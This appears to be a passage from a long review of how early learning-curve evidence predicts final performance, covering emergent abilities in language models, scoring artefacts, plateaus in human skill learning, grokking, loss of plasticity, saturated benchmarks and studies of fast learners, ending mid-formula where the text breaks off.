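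Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, at a rate that rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text. The same pattern appeared in a billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text. A better start and faster later learning went together here, probably because both came from more pretraining. The study didn't measure where performance levelled off, so it is unknown whether the faster learners would also end up higher.

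The performance measure can matter as much as the formula. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average score didn't extrapolate well, because the points a game awards don't necessarily rise smoothly as the player improves. The researchers instead compared every pair of programs on the same levels and used the share of levels each one won to calculate its Elo rating, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

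Elo ratings rose steadily with compute, by 241 points for every tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, a program with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about four levels in five. The trend in smaller runs gave accurate forecasts for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. However, a rating that rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase has no ceiling, so the trend can't be used to predict where progress would end. The best model size in Craftax also didn't grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue from this that some environments may have no scaling law.

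## Emergent abilities: sudden gains and the measurement critique

A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add weights, text and compute, but on some tests, small and medium-sized models do no better than guessing, and then a larger one does well. If these jumps are real, a lack of early progress is poor evidence of limited potential, because an observer could see no improvement across several sizes and give up just before the method started to work. Critics reply that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests.

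### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores typically stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. In many of their examples, the prompt contains a few solved cases followed by a new one to complete, and the model gets no further training. The table gives the model size at which some of these abilities appeared.

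| Ability | Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
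| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model scored at chance when given one solved example, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be why. PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, using about eight times as much compute.

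The benefits of a training method can also be emergent. Wei and colleagues describe a form of training on written instructions that made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks but improved models with roughly 100 billion, so a developer who had tried it only on small models would have dropped it.

But the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Another team soon got similar instruction-following from a model with 11 billion weights and a different architecture. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and changes to the architecture may explain this.

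A flat curve doesn't mean that performance will rise later, either. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still performed at chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, and Wei and colleagues accept that some abilities may never emerge.

### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the models may be improving steadily all along. Their argument concerns tokens, the word fragments or digits that a model produces one at a time, and has four steps:

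1. As models get larger, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability of producing the right token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly.
3. Many tests use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is right with probability p^L.
4. For long answers, p^L stays close to zero until p is fairly high and then climbs steeply.

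For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

When the probability of getting a token right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the exact-match score becomes more than five times as high. Until the probability reaches about 0.80, the exact-match score shows almost no improvement, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls throughout.

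Tests often have few questions and cover few model sizes, which makes the rise look even more sudden. On a test of 100 questions, a model with p = 0.60 will score zero more often than not, so it seems unable to do the task at all. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so even a gradual improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

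The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a wrong carry in a sum can make several digits wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely right than p^L predicts, and the rise is less steep. The formula therefore illustrates the effect but doesn't give its exact size.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same answers by counting the tokens that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly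 as the formula predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that other researchers' reports of emergence were concentrated in a few scoring methods. Of the 39 methods used in BIG-Bench, at most five showed any sign of it. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two methods: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

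The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two scoring methods. If most tasks use them, most jumps would appear under them even if the scoring method made no difference. Rescoring the same answers is better evidence, because only the scoring changes.

In their last experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The experiments prove that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it created every reported jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

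Their critique is mainly about whether the jumps are real. Whether anyone can predict them and whether they matter to users are separate questions.

### Multiple-choice tests and the value of a guess

Compounding can't explain a jump on a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter. Wei and colleagues had already made this point in 2022, when they discussed partial credit as a possible explanation. For such tests, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is that the score ignores how close the model came to picking the right option. They switched to the Brier score, which uses all the probabilities:

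B = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. The jumps that the LaMDA family of models had shown on some tasks disappeared under this score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that the Brier score can improve without ability improving. For example, two models might both ignore the question. One is always certain that the answer is A, and the other gives each of the four options a probability of 25%. If the right answers are evenly spread over the letters, the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second has 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores better, but neither has learned anything about the questions.

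Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing on a four-option test and count only scores below it as progress. On their reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. But they had to infer how those scores were scaled, so this part of their reply is less certain.

The same objection applies to other smooth measures. When a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D instead of some other word, it gives more probability to all four letters, including the right one. The smooth curve may therefore rise because the model follows the format better, even if its knowledge of the subject hasn't improved.

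### A threshold in loss

Du and colleagues also trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Two of these four were collections of exam questions, including MMLU, and the other two were mathematical word problems, one set in English and one in Chinese.

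The threshold remained on both exam collections when Du and colleagues used the probability of the right answer or the Brier score, for which guessing gives 0.75. In that comparison, they applied these measures only to the multiple-choice exams. They scored the word problems by exact match, so compounding may explain part of the threshold there.

Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually. The change of measure therefore removed the apparent leap from failure to success, but left a flat stretch that ended fairly sharply. That flat stretch makes a learner's ceiling hard to judge, because scores from before the threshold give no sign of the later climb.

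Models of different sizes with the same loss also had about the same scores. A smaller model can reach the threshold if it trains on enough text, which helps explain why the sizes in Wei and colleagues' table didn't hold for later models. The value of 2.2 doesn't apply to models in general, because loss depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens.

### Lucky and unlucky training runs

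Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which determines chance elements such as the initial weights. In one experiment, small networks practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

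In an invented example, successful runs score 90% and failed ones 10%, and the share of successes rises with size:

| Size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 90% |

The probability of success rises steadily with size, and one network in five can already do the task at the smallest size. But a developer who trains one model at each size will probably get results like the last column and conclude that the ability appears at size 3. The jump in those results is real, because each model either has the method or lacks it.

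In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually with network size. But at the small end of the range, successful runs appeared abruptly once the network had three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in much larger networks.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. This is evidence that a smoother measure doesn't always remove the jump.

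Zhao and colleagues then tried something closer to a real language model. They took Qwen2.5 models, randomised the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. This avoided pretraining dozens of large models from scratch. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models with half a billion weights scored near zero. At 10%, some scored near zero and the rest scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. Models with 1.5 billion weights were consistently at or above that level with only 10%.

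The split was also statistically significant in the loss on MMLU answers, while the ordinary training loss showed no such split. However, guessing on a four-option test would earn 25%, so a score near zero means the model isn't giving valid answers. The two groups differ mainly in whether the model relearned to answer in the required format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning.

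If Zhao and colleagues are right, a flat result from one small model may be bad luck, and repeated runs could give early warning. But detecting a rare success takes many runs. If 5% of runs succeed, the chance of at least one success in 20 runs is only 64%.

### Why a smooth measure isn't yet a forecast

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a smooth measure underlies every jump, a forecaster still has to convert that measure into the score people care about. This is easy in the ten-token example, because a per-token accuracy of 0.90 implies a score of 0.35. A year later, the same three researchers and several others found that the conversion is harder for multiple-choice tests.

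Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how probabilities are converted into scores for five families of models on 12 tests. For each question in a set of school science questions, they measured the correlation between compute and the probability that models assigned to the right answer. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead used the right answer's share of the combined probability of all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting these shares into right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship with compute further.

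Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2, it answers correctly. If it gives the right option 0.4 and one wrong option 0.6, it answers incorrectly. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting how probability will shift among the wrong options, and these shifts don't cancel out over many questions. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy didn't restore predictability. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether that would work.

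Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often test scores follow a simple trend at all. They went back over 46 tests from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and compared models' scores with their loss. Only 18 of the tests, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement, meaning that scores stayed close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

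| Pattern | What happens to scores as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | They get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | They change direction, for example by rising and then falling |
| Noisy | They improve, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | They show no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | They follow an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate |

Only some of the 61% of tests that were irregular were breakthroughs. The same test can also show different patterns in different studies. A test of common sense changed direction in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options. The second study found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in Gadre's study, which covered a wider range. Some curves may therefore look flat only because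 they cover too narrow a range.

Even the ranking of two sets of training text can depend on the measurement. Lourie and colleagues compared two collections of web text by how well models trained on each scored, at the same loss, on a conversational question-answering test. The ranking changed depending on whether they measured loss on web pages or on computer code.

### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

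When every existing model scores at chance on a task, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get around this by training small models further on the task itself. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples makes the improvement start even earlier.

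They describe the score with a flat line that bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the level of guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then fit a second formula to show how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. Finally, they extend this formula down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains.

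For example, suppose the rise begins at a loss of 2.4 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 2.3 with 500 and 2.2 with 50. Each tenfold reduction lowers E by 0.1, so with five examples in a prompt the rise should begin at about 2.1. If a developer's best model has a loss of 2.15, it would do no better than guessing without fine-tuning, but the developer could expect the next model to do better.

Snell and colleagues used partly trained versions of open models to test the method on four sets of questions, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. Their predictions of E were within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In some cases, they could predict the rise using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which it occurred.

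This is the most direct evidence that a flat curve can hide an improvement that can be forecast, but a factor of four in compute is a fairly short range. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights used about 13 times as much compute as the version with 13 billion. Snell and colleagues also chose tests on which larger models had already succeeded, so their results provide little evidence about how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. The method also needs examples of the task, often several hundred even for the smallest fine-tuning sets, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

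### When an almost correct answer is useless

A jump that comes entirely from the scoring method can still matter to the people who use a model. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails or goes to a stranger, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Exact match is the natural measure for these uses, because going from four wrong tokens to two doesn't help the user. Snell and colleagues similarly argue that the measure that matters most in many practical settings may itself be discontinuous.

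For other uses, partial success is valuable. A reader can still tell what a letter is about from a translation with two wrong words in ten, and one with a single wrong word is better. Schaeffer and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the best measure depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies on whether people's judgements of quality change abruptly.

The right measure also depends on the decision. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, a model gets only 11% of ten-token answers completely right, so a customer who needs fully correct answers has little reason to buy it. But its developer can see that it gets half as many tokens wrong as the previous model, which is a good reason to train a larger one.

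## Plateaus: a stalled learner, an exhausted method or a saturated test

A *plateau* is a stretch of a learning curve without measurable improvement. A single learner's scores can plateau and then rise, as scores sometimes do across model sizes. During a plateau, the scores alone don't show whether it will end.

*Plateaus and Asymptotes* argues that plateaus should be distinguished from true limits because people need different means to overcome them. A two-finger typist who has typed 40 words a minute for years may be close to the fastest speed that method allows. More of the same practice won't help much, but learning to touch-type might. According to the article, psychologists first argued over whether plateaus were real, then over whether learning ever levels off, and later over why experts settle below their best.

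### The telegraphers' plateau

William Bryan and Noble Harter made the plateau famous with two studies of telegraph operators, published in 1897 and 1899. Students' speed at sending Morse code rose fairly steadily, but their speed at receiving it stopped rising for weeks before climbing again. Bryan and Harter thought that a beginner listens for single letters, later for whole words, and later still for phrases. In their view, a student on the plateau is nearly as fast with letters as they will ever be, but letters still take up all their attention, so they can't yet listen for words. If this is right, a plateau is a stage of learning and isn't evidence of a low ceiling.

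Later psychologists doubted that the plateau existed. The textbook *Chapter 07* (2011) recounts that Fred Keller called it the "phantom plateau" and that Paul Fitts and Michael Posner found gradual improvement in almost all motor skills. Watson (2002), in a post to a mailing list on hearing research, admired Bryan and Harter's data but thought that statistically the plateaus were "more in the eye of the beholder".

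Random variation can easily produce something that looks like a plateau. Suppose a student gains one letter a minute every week, and each weekly test has a random error with a standard deviation of three letters a minute. Over five weeks the student gains five letters a minute, but there is a 12% chance that the last test score will be no better than the first. A forty-week record contains eight such stretches end to end, so on average about one will show no gain. Testing the student several times a week would reduce the error and remove most of these false plateaus.

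Testing letters, words and sentences separately would help more, because Bryan and Harter's account predicts a pattern that noise wouldn't produce. Speed on unconnected letters should already be near its limit when the plateau begins, and speed on connected text should rise sharply when the plateau ends.

### Getting worse before getting better

Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, suggest looking at what happens just after a plateau. When people try a new method, their performance often drops at first. If the method works, performance then jumps above where steady practice would have taken it.

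Destefano and Gray (2016) traced one such jump in detail in *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*. Nine students each played the video game Space Fortress for 31 hours, or 248 games. The player flies a small ship and scores points by destroying a fortress and the mines that chase the ship. Destroying the fortress takes ten spaced hits and then a quick double shot. A mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or another mine, and the fortress is invulnerable while a mine is on the screen.

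One player's score was level from hour 15 to hour 18, fell in hour 19 and jumped in hour 20. In hour 19 the player flew less well and missed more shots, but destroyed as many fortresses and mines as before. In the next two hours they began destroying far more mines within a second of destroying the fortress. Destefano and Gray infer that the player had been practising a new flight path. This path let the player prepare the fortress for destruction, hold back the final double shot, aim where the mine would probably appear, and then destroy both almost at once.

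In game 74, the same player had tried destroying the fortress so quickly that no mine ever appeared. Mines are also worth points, so their score fell by about 2,000, a fifth of its usual level, and they immediately gave up the idea. A dip may therefore mean that a player is experimenting, but the experiment may fail.

The separate count of mines and fortresses destroyed together makes the case for the jump convincing. The shape of the score curve is not evidence for it, because Destefano and Gray found their plateaus with an algorithm that sorts scores into four bands, and their own illustration shows that it turns even a perfectly smooth curve into steps. The case also rests on one player, whom the researchers picked because the player's record looked interesting.

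Donner and Hardy's learning curves from online brain-training exercises most often had two or three pieces, each a separate power law. If the breaks between pieces mark changes of method, that means one or two such changes per curve. Performance dropped at 78% of the breaks, and in more than 80% of cases the new curve overtook the continuation of the old one within 50 exercises. The first piece typically lasted about 125 exercises, spread over two to three months. Later pieces tended to have higher asymptotes, so an estimate of a person's ceiling based on the first piece would usually have been too low.

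These figures warrant caution. A single smooth curve already explained 86% of the variation that wasn't measurement noise, and the pieces raised this to 91%. The sample includes only people who finished at least 500 exercises, and those who got stuck for good may well have quit earlier. Hardy also worked for the company that sells the exercises.

### Plateaus that belong to nobody

Averaging can both hide plateaus and create them. Two invented learners each make a single leap of 40 points, but in different weeks:

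| Week | Learner A | Learner B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The average shows two modest gains with a plateau at 40 between them, although neither learner ever scored 40. A teacher who saw only the average might give both learners the same help, even though A has already found the method and B hasn't. The average of a hundred learners who leap in different weeks would rise smoothly. An average can also stay flat when nobody has stalled, for example if one learner gains 5 points a week while another loses 5 during a change of method.

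In *SpotLight on Dynamics of Individual Learning*, Rahman and Gray (2020) studied nine Space Fortress players over the same 31 hours. The players' average was a textbook practice curve, but it matched none of them, and Rahman and Gray call the average subject "a mythical beast". Donner and Hardy's averages likewise fitted a single power law almost perfectly.

The averages are still useful for some purposes. *Learning curves for point-of-care ultrasound image acquisition for novice learners* uses group plateaus to decide when to offer trainees more teaching, but warns that individuals may benefit from practicing beyond the group's plateau. Estimating one person's ceiling requires that person's own learning curve.

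Even an individual learning curve can mislead if it ends with the practice session. *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase* (Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues, 2024) describes gains that may appear long after performance in practice has levelled off. Some researchers think that reaching the plateau triggers these gains. It is therefore worth testing a stalled learner again after a break before concluding anything.

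### Networks that memorise first and generalise later

The most extreme plateaus on record come from small neural networks. In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round like a clock. The researchers represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half, where guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

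The network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. On the half of the table held out from training, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization *grokking*. An engineer who stopped at step 50,000, after fifty times as long as the memorising took, would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

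Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a similar network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Theirs learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible sums. They worked out that the trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotating around a circle, which gives the right answer for any pair. With that knowledge they could go back and measure how much of this mechanism was present at each stage:

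1. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples.
2. Until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation mechanism, while its performance on new sums stayed poor.
3. Until about pass 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and its performance on new sums rose quickly.

The network was learning throughout the flat stretch, but its memorised answers masked the new mechanism.

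In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023), Vikrant Varma and colleagues suggest why a network would replace memorised answers with a general rule when those answers are already right. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights. Memorising needs larger weights for every additional example, whereas a general rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. With enough examples, the rule gets the training answers right with smaller weights than memorising does, and weight decay slowly shifts the network towards it. With too few examples, memorising needs smaller weights and the shift should never happen. Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network that had already found the rule would lose it if it continued training on a small enough set of examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

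This can't be the whole explanation, because Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) produced grokking without weight decay. They argue that the network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. In both accounts, two solutions compete, and the one that generalizes develops more slowly.

Grokking shows that a very long plateau can end, but it doesn't show which plateaus will. Power and colleagues also tried a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the network never generalized within the steps they allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Until the network that grokked began to generalize, its test accuracy would have looked much like that of the network that never did. Nanda's measurements could distinguish the two, but only for a task whose solution the researchers had already worked out. An easier check is to add training examples,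 since Power and colleagues found that the delay shrinks quickly as the share of the table used for training grows.

### Networks that lose the capacity to learn

A network can also stall because earlier training has damaged its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of small tasks. In each task, it had to tell a new pair of picture types apart, with 600 training images of each type. The pairs were chosen at random, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones.

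In an earlier draft, the team reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves, so the hidden layers no longer helped. The network had become worse at learning new tasks rather than forgetting old ones, because the researchers tested it only on the task it had just practised.

In another of their experiments, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At every stage, the team also trained a new network from scratch on the same kinds, which is the comparison needed to recognise the problem. The experienced network was ahead at first, as expected, but by the end it was about 5 percentage points behind. If the task itself had become too hard, the new network would have stalled at the same level. Anyone judging the two approaches on the first few stages would have picked the one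 that ended up worse.

Dohare and colleagues found that in the declining networks, more and more units gave the same output for every picture, the weights grew, and the remaining units became less varied. A new network's random weights give it a wide range of features to build on, and ordinary training does not restore that variety once it is lost.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, supplies new random units throughout training. The algorithm continually estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output and occasionally replaces a very small number of the least useful ones. A new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning well over thousands of tasks. Weight decay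 also slowed the decline.

Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Dohare and Sutton, tested whether it is better to replace whole units or single connections in a follow-up study, *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2025). Replacing connections worked better in networks with few units and in networks with layer normalization, such as transformers. In other networks, the two methods worked equally well.

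Amir Joudaki and colleagues (2025) are less encouraging in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They show mathematically how training can trap a network in a state where some units have frozen or become copies of one another. They also argue that some of the properties that help a network do well on a fixed task, such as a preference for simple solutions with few independent features, push it towards these traps. If so, what helps a network on its first task may sometimes hurt it on later ones. But the analysis concerns networks whose tasks keep changing, so a network that trains once on a fixed body of data may never face the problem. Most of the experiments also used networks far smaller than today's language models.

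### Tests with nothing left to measure

Sometimes the learner is still improving but the test can't measure the improvement. Suppose a system's skill, s, rises by 3 points every year, and its chance of solving a problem of difficulty d is 1/(1 + e^(−(s − d))). The table shows its scores on an easy test, where every problem has difficulty 5, and a hard one, where every problem has difficulty 12.

| Year | Skill | Easy test | Hard test |
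|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 95% | 2% |
| 4 | 11 | 99.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 14 | 99.99% | 88% |

Skill grows by the same amount every year and has no ceiling, but scores on the easy test level off after year 3. If skill had stopped growing at 11, the year 5 score on the easy test would have been 99.8% instead of 99.99%, a difference too small for any test of ordinary length to detect. The stall would have been obvious immediately on the hard test, where the score would have been 27% instead of 88%. But the hard test is just as uninformative in the first two years, when scores stay near zero while skill more than doubles.

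The hardest section of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, went from mostly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. When this section, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier system, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The next system can gain at most 2.4 percentage points on it, however much better it is at mathematics. A forecaster who fitted an S-shaped curve to the Tier 4 scores would find a ceiling near 100%, but only because that is the test's maximum score.

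ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. At its launch in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, "ARC-AGI-3", March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026).

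Neither November score shows the model's ceiling. Changing the conditions raised its score by almost 30 points, so 70.3% was not its limit. The 100% score means it solved every puzzle in a set that people can also solve, but doesn't show how it would do on harder ones. The March score was no better as a guide because it was so close to the test's floor.

Differences near the top of a test are also hard to measure. On a 50-question test, a system that gets 3% of such questions wrong will still get full marks 22% of the time, even though it makes ten times as many mistakes as a system that gets 0.3% wrong. Telling the two apart reliably takes several hundred questions, or harder ones. It also takes a correct answer key, because if 2% of the official answers are wrong, a system that never makes a mistake will level off at 98%.

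## Do people who learn fast at first end up better?

Psychologists have compared quick and slow learners on foreign words, video games and school mathematics, and the quick ones usually do better on a later test. "Later" can mean five minutes or ten years. Almost none of these studies follows people until they stop improving, so the results concern retention or a later level, not a ceiling. Many studies also have trouble separating learning speed from starting level, because a person who already knows half the material will finish early without learning any faster. The participants here are ordinary volunteers, players and pupils. (Children selected for high ability and elite performers come in the next two sections.)

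### Words from an unfamiliar language

Researchers can keep starting level out of the comparison by teaching something that nobody in the study knows. In *Learning Efficiency* (Zerr, Berg and colleagues, 2018), 281 adults learned 45 Lithuanian words online. They saw each word with its English translation for four seconds. They then tried to type the translation of every word, and saw the right answer after each attempt. They were retested on the words they missed until they had recalled every word once. After one more look at the whole list and five minutes of Tetris, they took a final test on all 45 words.

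The average participant needed 8.3 tests to get through the list and remembered 33 words at the end. People who needed fewer tests remembered more, although they spent less time studying. The correlation between the number of tests and the final score was −0.57 on the first day and −0.48 about a day later, when participants repeated the task with new words. Learning speed was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two days.

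Scores on the first test predicted the final score much less well, with a correlation of 0.26 on the first day and 0.18 on the second. If we assume normal distributions, as before, the person who needed fewer tests on the first day would have the better final score in about 69% of random pairs, compared with 58% for the person with the higher first score. But we only know how many tests someone needs after they have learned the whole list, so that number is hardly an early predictor.

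Five minutes is a short delay, but the faster learners were still ahead after a week when Zerr (2017) tested 190 people for a master's thesis.

*Stable, flexible, common, and distinct behaviors support rule-based and information-integration category learning* describes a similar link in two experiments on sorting items into categories. People who reached moderate accuracy sooner were more accurate in the end. This comparison is less clean because the time someone takes to reach a fixed level depends on where they start as well as how fast they learn.

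### Players of an online game

Stafford and Dewar (2013), in *Tracing the trajectory of skill learning with a very large sample*, analysed the scores of 854,064 players of Axon, a free game in which the player makes a nerve cell grow by clicking quickly on nearby targets. Most people played only a few times, so Stafford and Dewar's main comparison included only the 45,672 who had played more than nine times. They sorted these players into five groups by each player's highest score and plotted each group's average score on every attempt. The groups with the highest scores were ahead from the first play and also improved faster.

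Stafford and Dewar conclude that people with higher initial scores tend to progress faster. The graph doesn't establish this, because they formed the groups by the outcome. Suppose there are four equally common types of player:

| First score | Improvement | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |

In this invented population, the first score does not predict improvement. Yet when players are grouped by their highest score, the top group started at 20 and gained 20, while the bottom group started at 10 and gained 10, which is the pattern Stafford and Dewar found. A fairer test would group players by their first few scores and then measure how much they improve on later plays.

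Stafford and Dewar also found that players whose first five scores varied more had higher averages on plays six to ten, with a correlation of 0.59. They suggest that these players may have been trying out different approaches, which would fit the evidence that reinforcement learning suffers when a model stops trying alternatives. To check that the correlation wasn't an accident, they shuffled scores among all players. But shuffling also removes differences in ability, so it can't rule out the possibility that good players' scores just vary more.

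### Early mathematics and achievement at 15

*What's Past Is Prologue* (Tyler Watts and colleagues, 2014) used data from an American study that followed children from before school until they were 15. Mathematics scores at four and a half predicted scores at 15, even after the researchers adjusted for early reading, other cognitive skills and family background. Growth in mathematics between four and a half and first grade was an even stronger predictor.

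This looks like direct evidence for early speed, but growth is hard to separate from the level it leads to. Suppose a researcher predicts the later score with

later score = a · start + b · gain

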